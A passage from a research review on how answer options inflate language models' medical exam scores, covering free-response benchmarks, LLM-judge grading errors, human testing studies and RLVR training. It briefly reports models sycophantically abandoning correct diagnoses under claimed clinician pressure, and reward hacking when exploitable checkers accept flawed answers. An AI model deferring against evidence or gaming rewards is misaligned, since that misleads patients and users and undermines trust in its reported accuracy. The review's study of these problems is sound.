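The two largest drops were in MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, and Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the options. On MedBullets, however, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, about the same as the average model. Shorter reasoning may also have enlarged the biggest drops. The three models that lost more than 35 points used about 90% fewer tokens without the options. MedGemma 27B used only about 180 tokens per question, including the prompt. The questions average 82 words, so it can have written very little reasoning before answering. These token counts are rough, because the prompts differed between formats and the multiple-choice figures include 500 questions from a fourth collection. Shorter reasoning can't explain the whole effect, since Qwen 3.7 Plus used only a quarter fewer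 tokens and still lost 28.9 points.

The models may also have memorized exam questions, because all three collections are public. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question, which the best models did for about a quarter of the set. Models were more accurate on questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 without. This link may not come from memory, because it disappeared in comparisons of different models on the same question, which suggests that some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. The models also rarely reproduced the exact wording when given the first half of a question. Any remembered answers would inflate scores both with and without the options.

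Older models lost about as much or more. *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education* (Singh, Alyakin and Alber, 2025) is a peer-reviewed paper on FreeMedQA, a benchmark that pairs each multiple-choice question with a free-response version. The preprint, *It is Too Many Options* (2025), reports that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored an average of 39.4 points lower on the free-response questions.

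### Diagnosis from evidence that arrives in pieces

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 cases from five datasets. It gave them the evidence over several turns, to imitate how a patient's history and test results usually come out during a conversation, and asked for a diagnosis after the last turn. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without.

| Dataset | Cases | With options | Without options | Drop (points) |
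|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 600 | 73.7% | 55.8% | 17.9 |
| MedMCQA | 174 | 85.7% | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Dermatology, public teaching materials | 100 | 79.7% | 44.3% | 35.4 |
| Dermatology, written by specialists | 99 | 86.9% | 62.2% | 24.7 |
| MedBullets | 62 | 63.1% | 39.3% | 23.8 |

Every model did worse without options on every dataset. On the public dermatology cases, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's accuracy fell from 79% to 25%. Even GPT-5-mini, which answered all the specialists' dermatology cases correctly with options, fell to 84.8% without them.

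The instructions also differed. In the multiple-choice version, the models had to wait silently for the question and then return only an answer and a confidence score, while in the open version they could briefly explain their reasoning. Removing the options therefore gave the models more room to reason, whereas in *From Small to Large* it gave them less. Accuracy still fell, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. However, the open version did not instruct the models to wait, so some may have settled on a diagnosis too early and stuck with it.

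*ROUNDS* also offers little evidence that medical models depend more on the options than general-purpose models do. With the five datasets weighted by size, the two MedGemma models had the smallest drops of the seven, at about 15 and 12 points. The other two medical models, both from the Med42 family, lost 20 and 23 points, which is within the range of 18 to 28 points for the three general-purpose models.

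The grading probably made the overall gap look too small. A program first compared each diagnosis with the options by text similarity, and GPT-5-mini then judged the cases it could not settle. Two resident physicians reviewed a sample of these judgments. They confirmed only 46 of 67 accepted matches and found a missed match in 1 of 68 rejections. Many of the doubtful matches were related conditions or more specific forms of the correct diagnosis. Matches accepted by GPT-5-mini accounted for about 22 of the 57 percentage points that the models averaged without options. If the physicians' confirmation rate held for all of those matches, the true average would be nearer 50%. On the other hand, Fang and colleagues counted any diagnosis that matched no option as wrong, even if it was clinically reasonable.

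### Keeping a correct diagnosis

Fang and colleagues tested how models respond to disagreement, which can arise in a consultation but not in an exam. After each model gave its diagnosis, they sent one more message proposing a particular wrong diagnosis and asking the model to reconsider. They attributed this opinion either to several experienced clinicians or to neighbors without medical training. The message contained no new evidence, and the models could abstain.

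The neighbors' advice had little effect on accuracy, but the clinicians' advice lowered it sharply. GPT-5-mini scored 72.9% without advice, 72.8% after hearing from the neighbors and 58.7% after hearing from the clinicians. In the same three conditions, MedGemma 27B scored 61.4%, 61.8% and 25.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter Med42 scored 46.2%, 42.3% and 7.7%. The models seldom abstained in response to the conflict. MedGemma 27B changed 320 correct diagnoses to wrong ones and 77 to abstentions, and 97% of the new wrong diagnoses repeated the suggestion.

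Some of this deference is reasonable. The message said that the clinicians had reviewed the case independently, and a junior doctor who heard that would also have second thoughts. When Fang and colleagues changed only the description of the source, the gap between the two kinds of advice for GPT-5-mini shrank from about 14 points to 7. But a model that loses more than four fifths of its accuracy, as the smaller Med42 did, is giving almost no weight to the evidence it has already read.

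Another version of the message named both the correct diagnosis and the wrong one, without saying how many clinicians supported each. With this message, GPT-5-mini scored 82.9%, ten points more than it did unaided, and the smaller Med42 scored 66.1%, a gain of 20 points. The message in effect gave the models two options. Some of the gain must be luck, because a random choice would be right half the time, but Fang and colleagues also suggest that models find it easier to recognize a correct diagnosis than to produce one.

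### Exams without a correct option

Other researchers keep the answer options but make them less useful. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in only 68 of them, presumably because many of the others had a second defensible option.

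Six models answered the 68 confirmed questions with and without answer options, writing out their reasoning each time. Without the options, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini, and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few questions, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

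Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made the same substitution on a much larger scale. They collected about 38,000 questions from exams for Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, and tested 21 models. On the English version of the final exam for medical graduates, the substitution reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 82.6% to 14.1%, a far larger fall than in the study by Bedi and colleagues. The two studies used different questions and different instructions. Lasik and colleagues asked for the answer alone, so the model could not work out a diagnosis first and find that it was missing from the list.

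One model, a small medical model called MediPhi, improved from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish version of the same exam. Lasik and colleagues attribute this to a habit of choosing "none of the answers is correct". That option was right on every altered question, so the test can't distinguish the habit from good judgment.

They also changed questions whose options combine several claims. One question lists three numbered statements about chemotherapy and offers combinations such as "1,2" and "2 only", which allow the same kind of elimination as the Swiss law questions. The altered version asks for all the true statements, and only the exact set earns credit. Similarly, they removed options such as "answers A and B are correct" and asked the model to select every correct answer.

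The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost an average of 28.4 points on the English exams and 31.0 on the Polish ones across these three kinds of change. The models could still see the options or statements, so these losses don't measure the same thing as the similar drop in *From Small to Large*. Some of the loss also comes from stricter scoring. Guessing succeeds less often because three statements can form seven non-empty sets, while the original question offers five options.

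Lasik and colleagues removed the options altogether from another group of questions. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% across the exams, and only one other model averaged above 50%. The models performed weakly without the options, but we can't tell how much the format affected their scores because the paper doesn't report results for the same questions with options.

### When a good answer gets a bad grade

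In *Few shot chain-of-thought driven reasoning to prompt LLMs*, Nachane, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2024) rewrote MedQA questions to make sense without options. In one of the original questions, a 49-year-old man with high blood pressure, who also takes amlodipine, develops muscle cramps and weakness four weeks after starting hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic. Examinees must choose the drug that would most likely have prevented this if added to his treatment: torsemide, nifedipine, eplerenone or hydralazine.

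The cramps suggest low potassium, a common side effect of hydrochlorothiazide. Torsemide would make the body lose more potassium, nifedipine belongs to the same class as the amlodipine he already takes, and hydralazine does not help the body retain potassium. A model can use these facts to choose eplerenone, the correct option, by elimination.

The rewritten question asks "which medication" would have prevented the condition, and the reference answer is eplerenone. If a model answered spironolactone, an older drug that conserves potassium in much the same way, a doctor would probably accept it, and might accept amiloride as well. But a judge that compares answers with the reference may well mark spironolactone wrong. Similarly, a judge might reject fosfomycin if the reference answer were nitrofurantoin.

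Human graders can err in the other direction and overstate a model's accuracy. Nachane and colleagues had eight final-year medical students rate open-ended answers from two Llama 2 models. With the better of two prompts, the students agreed with 83% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter model and 87% of those from the 70-billion-parameter one. When given the options, the smaller model chose the right one only about 41% of the time, and the larger model 50% to 52%. The models are very unlikely to have been that much more accurate without the options. The students were also judging the quality of the reasoning, and probably accepted plausible answers that differed from the answer key.

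*Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, a review of studies on ear, nose and throat medicine, also reports worse results on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. But it distinguishes multiple-choice from single-choice questions, so the former may have several correct answers, which would make them harder than the usual kind.

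Some questions have no single correct answer without the options. The set used in *From Small to Large* includes the stem "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Without options, any true statement about that tooth would be correct. Another stem asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing, and the reference answer is CRISPR. GPT-OSS 20B answered "CRISPR-Cas9" and got credit. TALENs, an earlier gene-editing tool, would have been just as correct but would not have matched the reference.

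Both examples come from MedMCQA, where the average drop was 35.6 points, compared with about 28 on each of the other two collections. *ROUNDS* used only MedMCQA questions that ask for a diagnosis, and the drop was 14.1 points. The two studies tested different models and graded them differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that many of the points lost on MedMCQA come from questions that can't be answered properly without their options.

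Checking the judge against a human reviewer only partly solves this problem. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked a licensed veterinarian to review 50 of the judge's decisions, and the veterinarian agreed with 49. The other was a borderline case in which the judge accepted the model's answer of "DNA damage" when the reference specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. This is good evidence that the judge applies the reference answer faithfully, but much weaker evidence that the reference covers every acceptable answer.

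Lasik and colleagues' judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted 270 of 743 answers, while medical experts accepted 220. Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect) was 0.65. A senior physician then examined 71 cases in which one expert had disagreed with the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges. In 20 of them, the model had answered a reasonable reading of the question that differed from the one the answer key was based on, and the expert had accepted 19 of these answers. Three of the questions had originally asked which statement was false. Without the options, the models made up their own false statements, which was a valid response to the question as written.

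In another 14 cases, the answer contained the expected information but also an error elsewhere. The experts rejected all 14, while the AI judges tended to accept such answers. A judge that checks only for the reference answer can therefore be too strict about alternative treatments and too lenient about mistakes in the rest of the answer. The proportions are uncertain because many of the cases with a different reading came from one expert whose ratings were out of line with the others'. Without that expert, cases with a different reading make up 7 of 43.

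### Did multiple-choice training cause the gap?

Multiple-choice exam scores overstate how often a model will name the right diagnosis without options. Grading problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. In *ROUNDS*, where every case asked for a diagnosis, accuracy fell by 20 points when the options were removed, even though the judge graded free answers too leniently.

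None of these studies shows that training on multiple-choice questions caused the gap, because they compare finished models that differ in size, training data and developer, rather than one model before and after such training. Some gap would be likely even without such training, since picking the right answer from a list is usually easier than recalling it, for both people and models.

The Polish study comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because it includes both Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B, the medical model Google built from it. On the original versions of the altered questions, Gemma scored 60.0% and MedGemma 60.8%. On the altered versions they scored 19.9% and 14.1%, and on the open-ended questions 46.8% and 43.3%. Medical tuning seems to have left the exam score unchanged while slightly lowering unaided accuracy. But such tuning combines several kinds of further training,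 and these scores can't show which was responsible. The pattern may also not hold on other questions, since *ROUNDS* found unusually small gaps for MedGemma.

*Context Matching is not Reasoning* uses clinical multiple-choice questions to compare three ordinary models with reasoning models built from them. Answers became inconsistent when the researchers broke the usual assumptions of the format, particularly in smaller models, and reasoning sometimes made this worse. But reasoning training covers much more than medical exams, and two of the reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

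## Is choosing an answer the same ability as producing one?

If choosing an answer and producing one are the same ability, training on multiple-choice questions should improve both, but if they share only some steps, the training may improve only those steps.

### The steps that the options remove

Doctors also work by elimination when they draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and cross out those that don't fit the evidence. A good multiple-choice question requires students to weigh evidence in the same way and use much of the same knowledge. *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place* (Hift, 2014) defends multiple-choice exams on these grounds. In one example, a student has to choose a treatment for a 24-year-old woman with nosebleeds, wasting and swollen lymph nodes. The student must work out what is wrong,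 apply general knowledge to her case, and judge which of several treatments suits her best.

Chandak and colleagues found that language models given a multiple-choice question typically start by trying to solve it, as they often would without options. If their answer isn't listed, they try again or go through the options one by one.

But a doctor has to write the list of candidates before crossing anything out, and an exam question comes with the list already written.

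| Step in answering unaided | What changes when there are options |
|---|---|
| Work out what kind of answer the question calls for, and how specific it should be | The options show this |
| Think of candidate answers | The options supply them |
| Decide when the list of candidates is complete | The exam normally guarantees that a correct answer is listed |
| Weigh the candidates against the evidence | This step remains, but only the listed candidates matter |
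| Decide whether to answer, ask for more information or do nothing | The model must pick an option, so it can ask or wait only if the list includes that |
| State the answer in enough detail to act on | A letter is enough |

A model can choose an answer that it would not have produced, because the options supply the candidates. Suppose a model has to treat the pregnant woman, and its first two candidates are unsuitable drugs that the exam doesn't list, while its third is nitrofurantoin. It would answer wrongly without the options but correctly with them. In Chandak and colleagues' formal description, a response given without options has to belong to the set of all correct answers, whereas a model with options only has to separate one member of that set from a few wrong answers.

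Choosing an answer and producing one are nearly the same ability when the possible answers are few and obvious, as when the question is whether a bone is broken. They differ most when the examinee has to build the answer. ETS, a US testing organization, notes that a multiple-choice test can show whether mathematics students can solve many kinds of problems, but not whether they can construct a proof.

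### What exams show about people

Education researchers have compared multiple-choice and short-answer questions for decades, but most of their studies gave the same people the same questions twice or used different questions in each format. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, avoided both problems by randomly assigning the format within a real internal medicine exam. They took 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam and made a second version of each without options, changing only the final wording, for example from "which of the following is" to "what is". Each student answered two questions in each format and never saw the same question twice.

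Three physicians judged 29 of the questions too ambiguous to grade without the answer options. On the other 71, students answered 80% correctly with options and 65% without. Education researchers use the term "cueing" for the help that options give, and *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* cites an earlier estimate of 11 points. Blind guessing explains very little of the 15-point difference. Guessers would spread across all the options, but on the average question only 1% of students chose the least popular one. Students also took 22 seconds longer without options. Typing a short phrase takes less time than that, so producing an answer probably took extra thought.

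The same exam also provides good evidence that choosing and producing answers draw on a shared ability. Apart from the questions being tested, the exam was entirely multiple-choice. The average correlation between a student's result on a single question and their exam score was 0.19 for short-answer questions and 0.18 for multiple-choice ones. Exam scores therefore predicted how well students produced answers about as well as they predicted how well students chose them.

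Other studies reach similar conclusions. Hift's review concludes that the two formats measure essentially the same thing in mathematics, the physical sciences, biology and medicine. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) used large international tests of reading and mathematics and found that scores in each format correlated at about 0.5 with school grades. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) describes an experiment in which 199 eighth-graders took tests with identical content in different formats. The results showed little sign of a format effect in mathematics, and weak evidence that the open verbal questions measured something different.

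Two exams can correlate only moderately and still measure a single ability, because each measures it imperfectly. The highest expected correlation between two tests of the same ability is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means a test has no random error. Mee and colleagues cite an earlier medical exam with reliabilities of 0.69 for multiple choice and 0.73 for short answers. Scores on two such tests would correlate at only about 0.71 even if the tests measured exactly the same thing.

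Across the 71 questions, the correlation between difficulty with options and difficulty without them was 0.64, and 13 questions were easier without options. About 176 students answered each short-answer question, which gives a standard error of roughly 4 percentage points, so chance may explain some of the 13. One of the questions that became much harder without options asked for the next step in diagnosis, and the correct answer was that the patient needed no further tests. Without seeing that option, students may have assumed that the examiner wanted a test.

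### Why a high correlation doesn't guarantee transfer

A correlation across people shows that those who do well in one format tend to do well in the other. It doesn't show what happens to one score when training raises the other. Suppose each student's scores have two parts:

multiple-choice score = *K* + *S*

open-ended score = *K* + *P*

Here *K* is knowledge of medicine, *S* is skill at using options, and *P* is skill at producing answers. If *K* has a standard deviation of 10 points, *S* and *P* have standard deviations of 3, and all three are independent, the two scores correlate at 100/109, or about 0.92. If a course in exam technique raises every student's *S* by 8 points, multiple-choice scores rise by 8 points, but open-ended scores and the correlation don't change. A course that raised every student's *K* by 8 points would improve both scores and also leave the correlation at 0.92.

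Most medical students who prepare for a multiple-choice exam also attend lectures and see patients, which adds to *K*. A model trained only on multiple-choice questions gets no such other practice, so findings about students may not apply to it.

Hift's conclusion is also limited to final exams, which measure what students have already learned. The review leaves open whether multiple-choice tests are as good for learning. It reports evidence that recalling information strengthens memory of it, and that some critics worry students will not learn to construct answers if no exam requires it. One complained that students prepare for "knowing which choice to make instead of discerning which choices exist".

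An experiment by Sam and colleagues, which Mee and colleagues review, gives a small hint of transfer in people. Students answered the same 60 questions in multiple-choice and short-answer formats, with some starting with each. The gap between formats was much smaller when the multiple-choice version came first, presumably because students remembered the options. But this is transfer to the same questions, and doctors seeing patients have rarely just read the same question with its answer listed.

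*AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (Thomas, Abijuru Kamikazi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multiple-choice or open answers better predict how well people teach. In the study, 86 college students who tutored younger children in mathematics took lessons on skills such as reacting to a child's mistake, and answered both kinds of question about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored transcripts of their tutoring sessions. Open answers predicted these scores clearly better than multiple-choice answers did, and averaging the two was hardly better than using open answers alone.

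The link was weak in either case, since a difference of one standard deviation in lesson scores went with only 0.25 standard deviations in tutoring. Gemini graded both the open answers and the tutoring, which may explain some of the open answers' advantage. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the link was weak partly because the lessons indicated when a skill was needed, while in a real session tutors had to notice the moment themselves. An exam question can similarly indicate to a student that there is a diagnosis to make.

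### Do models get the same questions right in both formats?

Removing the answer options can lower models' scores without changing their ranking. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about facts in that day's BBC articles. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70.2% to 71.1% without options, depending on which of three LLM judges graded the answers. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the chatbots' ranking under each judge matched their multiple-choice ranking.

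The chatbots differed widely in ability, which makes a stable ranking more likely. In the main two-week study, their multiple-choice scores ranged from 69.0% to 95.6%. Failures to find the right source caused over 70% of the errors, and better search helps in both formats. Rankings are less stable when models are closer in ability or differ in how much they rely on the options. In the comparison by Chandak and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings when models had to write their own answers, while several small commercial chat models rose.

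A model can get different questions right in the two formats even when the ranking is stable. Chandak and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solve hard mathematics problems with and without options. Agreement between the two sets of results, corrected for chance with Scott's π, was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them. In another version, the model saw one option at a time and had to accept the correct one and reject all the others. Its average score was then about 50%, close to its score of about 52% without options, but π was only 0.43. With averages this close to 50%, that means the two results differed on more than a quarter of the problems.

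Chandak and colleagues had people grade free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. An LLM judge given the reference answer agreed with the human grades far more than multiple-choice results did. The comparison favors the judge because it grades the same answers people graded, while the multiple-choice results come from separate attempts at the questions. Comparing two free-form attempts would show how much of the disagreement between multiple-choice results and human grades comes from models answering inconsistently from one attempt to the next.

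*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two abilities on questions about audio recordings that last from ten minutes to over two hours. Each question had a version with four options and an open version, and LLM judges scored the open answers against a rubric. On the open versions, five closed models earned an average of 53.8% of the rubric score for questions they answered correctly with options, and 34.1% for those they got wrong.

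Huang and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well a model's multiple-choice result predicts the quality of its open answer. The AUC is the probability that the model's open answer is better on a randomly chosen question it got right with options than on a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the multiple-choice result does not predict the quality of the open answer, and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. The AUC was 0.65 for the five models together and ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 for individual models.

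Lucky guesses alone would not produce an AUC that low. The models chose the right option 68.6% of the time. They could have reached that accuracy by knowing 58% of the answers and guessing blindly among four options on the rest, or by knowing 37% and ruling out two options before guessing on the rest. If their open scores depended only on what they knew, the AUC would be about 0.92 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. Elimination could therefore explain a large part of the weak relationship. The rubrics probably explain some of the rest, since they also give credit for supporting details and their timing, which the options don't test.

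Huang and colleagues then looked only at open answers that were clearly good or clearly bad, which left out about 39% of the pairs.

| | Good open answer | Bad open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong with options | 6% | 15% |

In one case, all five models correctly chose 08:12 as the time when a customer's testimonial begins, but none gave that time without the options. Two quoted the testimonial's opening sentence but gave the wrong time for it. Across all questions about when something happens, the open-ended scores were 53% of the multiple-choice scores. On counting questions, the models did poorly in both formats, so the options gave little help.

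The two formats agreed even less in a small study of real patients. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems on 32 difficult cases, mostly in orthopedics and nearly all with X-rays or other images. Six patients appeared in both formats, so the seven systems produced 42 pairs of results. In 16 pairs, the system passed in one format and failed in the other. The pass was in free response ten times and in multiple choice six times, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45).

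The systems passed 8 of the 42 multiple-choice tests and 12 of the 42 free-response tests, but passed both tests in only two of the 42 pairs. If the results were unrelated, there would be about 2.3 such pairs on average (8 × 12 / 42). For these six patients, passing in one format did not make passing in the other more likely.

Six patients are too few for a general estimate, and the format did not cause every flip. The systems sometimes changed their answers when asked the same question on another date, and Sharma and colleagues graded only one response per case. Their multiple-choice standard was also unusually strict, because they counted a correct letter only if the system had read the image properly and reasoned soundly. In one case all seven systems chose the right option, but three were marked wrong because they had misread the image.

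The graders' notes describe how each format could help a system pass. A free response could pass by mentioning every reasonable plan, while a multiple-choice answer had to commit to one. For a patient with several leg injuries, four systems passed with the list of options and only two without it. Most of the failures came from missing a second fracture or failing to diagnose the injury at all. Being free to ask for more information made little difference, since no system expressed doubt or asked for better images in any case it failed.

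### When options make a question harder

Six of the ten passes that occurred only in free response came from one case, a patient with degenerative disease of the neck. All seven systems passed this case without options, but only one passed it with them. The results were similar for a question in *LongAudioSpan* that asked for a summary. All five models answered correctly without options and incorrectly with them, and four chose the same, more dramatic distractor.

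Students sometimes find a question easier without answer options. Education researchers call this negative cueing and have usually attributed it to a single very attractive wrong option. Mee and colleagues tested that explanation on the 13 questions that showed the effect and found no clear support for it.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that models scored higher on several tests of their behavior when they weren't given answer options. Five models answered matched versions of 220 questions, and the scores below combine all five.

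| Test | Desired behavior | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | Answering exam questions correctly | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A possible explanation is that a list of options presents a stereotyped or flattering answer that the model might not have produced on its own. On MMLU, the list may instead supply a fact the model could not otherwise recall. Options would then help when the model has trouble producing the right answer, but hurt when they include a wrong answer it is prone to choose.

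Differences in grading could also contribute. A program checked the letter answers, while an LLM judge scored the open ones, so Gringras treats the gaps as differences between whole testing procedures. Open answers also leave room to hedge. Many BBQ questions are ambiguous, and the correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. But hedging on those questions can't explain the BBQ result, because the gap was larger on the 28 questions with a definite answer, where the models scored 91.1% with options and 99.3% without.

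The effect also depends on the model. On the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 42.1% to 75.0% without options, while GPT-5.2 improved only from 57.1% to 60.0%.

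## What does a reward for the right letter teach?

RLVR on multiple-choice questions rewards a model for choosing the right letter, whatever reasoning came before it. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the training of their medical model. A 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and asthma has chest pain, and the model has to choose a drug to add to aspirin. It wrote that he should take aspirin, clopidogrel and beta-blockers. It then rejected propranolol, a beta-blocker, as a drug for stable angina, and chose clopidogrel. Clopidogrel is correct, so the response earns the full reward. But the model never mentioned the man's asthma, which propranolol can dangerously worsen. A treatment plan based on the same reasoning would have included a beta-blocker.

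A model can reason badly, choose the correct answer anyway, and be rewarded for it. Guo and colleagues call this a spurious reward. They argue that spurious rewards encourage the model to keep reasoning badly, and that the choice of distractors determines how common these rewards are.

### How flawed reasoning earns rewards

A model can earn a reward by reasoning soundly to the right option, or by reasoning badly and choosing it anyway. Guo and colleagues add the two probabilities:

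P(reward) = P(correct | valid) × P(valid) + P(correct | flawed) × P(flawed)

The part after the plus sign is the probability of a spurious reward. It depends on how often the model chooses correctly after flawed reasoning, which they write as

P(correct | flawed) = (1 − λ)*s* + λ/*n*

Here *n* is the number of options, λ is how often the model guesses blindly, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and *s* is the probability that its flawed reasoning still leads to the right option when it isn't guessing blindly. Weak distractors make *s* high because even flawed reasoning can rule them out. Strong distractors make *s* low because they match common mistakes, so a model that makes one of those mistakes picks the distractor.

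Suppose a model answers a four-option question 100 times. Its reasoning is valid in 20 responses, and valid reasoning always leads to the right option. If the model guesses blindly in the other 80, it gets 20 of them right, and half of its 40 rewards are spurious. Now suppose it guesses in only half of the flawed responses (λ = 0.5). With weak distractors (*s* = 0.7), it chooses correctly in 47.5% of the 80 flawed responses, or 38, and about 66% of its rewards are spurious. With strong distractors (*s* = 0.1), it chooses correctly in only 17.5%, or 14, because flawed reasoning is then less successful than blind guessing, and the spurious share falls to about 41%.

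Adding options helps much less than making the wrong ones more plausible. With ten options and the same weak distractors, flawed reasoning would still lead to the right letter 40% of the time, and about 62% of the rewards would be spurious.

Guo and colleagues also measured spurious rewards directly, by having DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the reasoning in sampled responses and people verify its judgments. The rate of spurious rewards fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. If the models had guessed blindly whenever their reasoning was flawed, and flawed reasoning had been equally common with two options and ten, the rate would have fallen to about 5%. The models could therefore probably find the right option some of the time despite their errors, although longer lists may also have produced more flawed reasoning.

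### Why guessing need not win

Training can discourage guessing even if half of the rewards are spurious. GRPO compares each response with the average of its group, so a way of answering becomes more common only if it earns more than average. In the guessing example, valid reasoning earns 1, flawed reasoning earns 0.25 on average, and the overall average is 0.4. A lucky guess gets the same positive advantage as a sound answer, but the model makes three unlucky guesses for each lucky one, which training discourages.

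Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after valid reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, *p* the share of responses with valid reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, the average advantages are

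valid reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −*p*(α − β)/σ

Valid reasoning therefore gains whenever α is greater than β. The table applies these formulas to the four-option examples.

| After flawed reasoning, the model | Chance of a correct choice | Spurious share of rewards | Average advantage of valid reasoning | Average advantage of flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly | 25% | 50% | +1.22 | −0.31 |
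| Guesses half the time, weak distractors | 47.5% | 66% | +0.85 | −0.21 |
| Guesses half the time, strong distractors | 17.5% | 41% | +1.39 | −0.35 |

Training still pushes the model toward valid reasoning when the distractors are weak, but more slowly. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about imperfect checkers in general. They define *J* as the rate at which a checker accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If "good" means validly reasoned, *J* equals α − β here. In their idealized model of GRPO, the share of bad responses falls toward zero when *J* is positive, drifts when *J* is zero, and rises toward one when *J* is negative. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the size of *J* affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. By their formula, the model in the example would initially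 move toward valid reasoning about 39% more slowly with the weak distractors than with the strong ones.

Rad and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, and accuracy did switch from rising to falling around *J* = 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) likewise conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of those studies, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved from 4.8% on a mathematics benchmark to 75.9% when all the rewards were right, and to 72.0% when they were reversed for 40% of the training questions. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Slower learning can also mean a worse final model, because developers stop training when the budget runs out.

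Flawed reasoning seems to become less common during training in mathematics. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of various models' correct answers before reinforcement learning, and the share fell considerably during training. Wen and colleagues found that RLVR made a 32-billion-parameter model more likely to produce a correct answer with correct reasoning, according to an LLM judge. But mathematics problems usually have no list of options, so a flawed solution seldom reaches the right number. The difference between α and β is probably much smaller on a medical question with three implausible distractors.

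### When elimination pays as well as derivation

A model can't produce "valid reasoning" at will, because the term describes a response that turned out well. It can vary how often it uses a particular method, such as working out the answer from the stem or eliminating options. When working out the answer fails, eliminating options can earn more reward.

Suppose a model tries to derive the answer to a hard question in half its attempts and eliminates options in the other half. Derivation succeeds 60% of the time and elimination 75%. The average reward is 0.675, so elimination has an average advantage of about +0.16 and derivation about −0.16. Training then makes elimination more common, even though every successful derivation was valid. The theorem by Wen and colleagues still holds, because it compares sound reasoning with unsound reasoning and doesn't cover which method the model will come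 to use more often.

If both methods succeed equally often, the reward favors neither, but one may still disappear. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of response earn the same high reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. A language model that mostly goes through the options at the start of training could therefore end up doing so almost exclusively. This result also assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Such a penalty would probably preserve some variety. Questions on which elimination always works have no effect on training, since all the responses earn the same reward.

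*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a similar argument about science problems. When a model can't derive an answer, guessing one and checking it is better than giving up, and a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model derived the answer or guessed and checked it. The paper presents this as a conjecture and calls for a controlled training experiment to test it.

Elimination also differs from a random error because the model can use it whenever it sees a list of options. Gupta and Joshi find that errors a model can trigger deliberately do far more damage than random ones. In one experiment they review, a checker wrongly accepted arithmetic answers that contained the word "python", and the model's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Not every flaw spreads this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models to write code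 against incomplete tests that accepted some wrong programs, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow during training.

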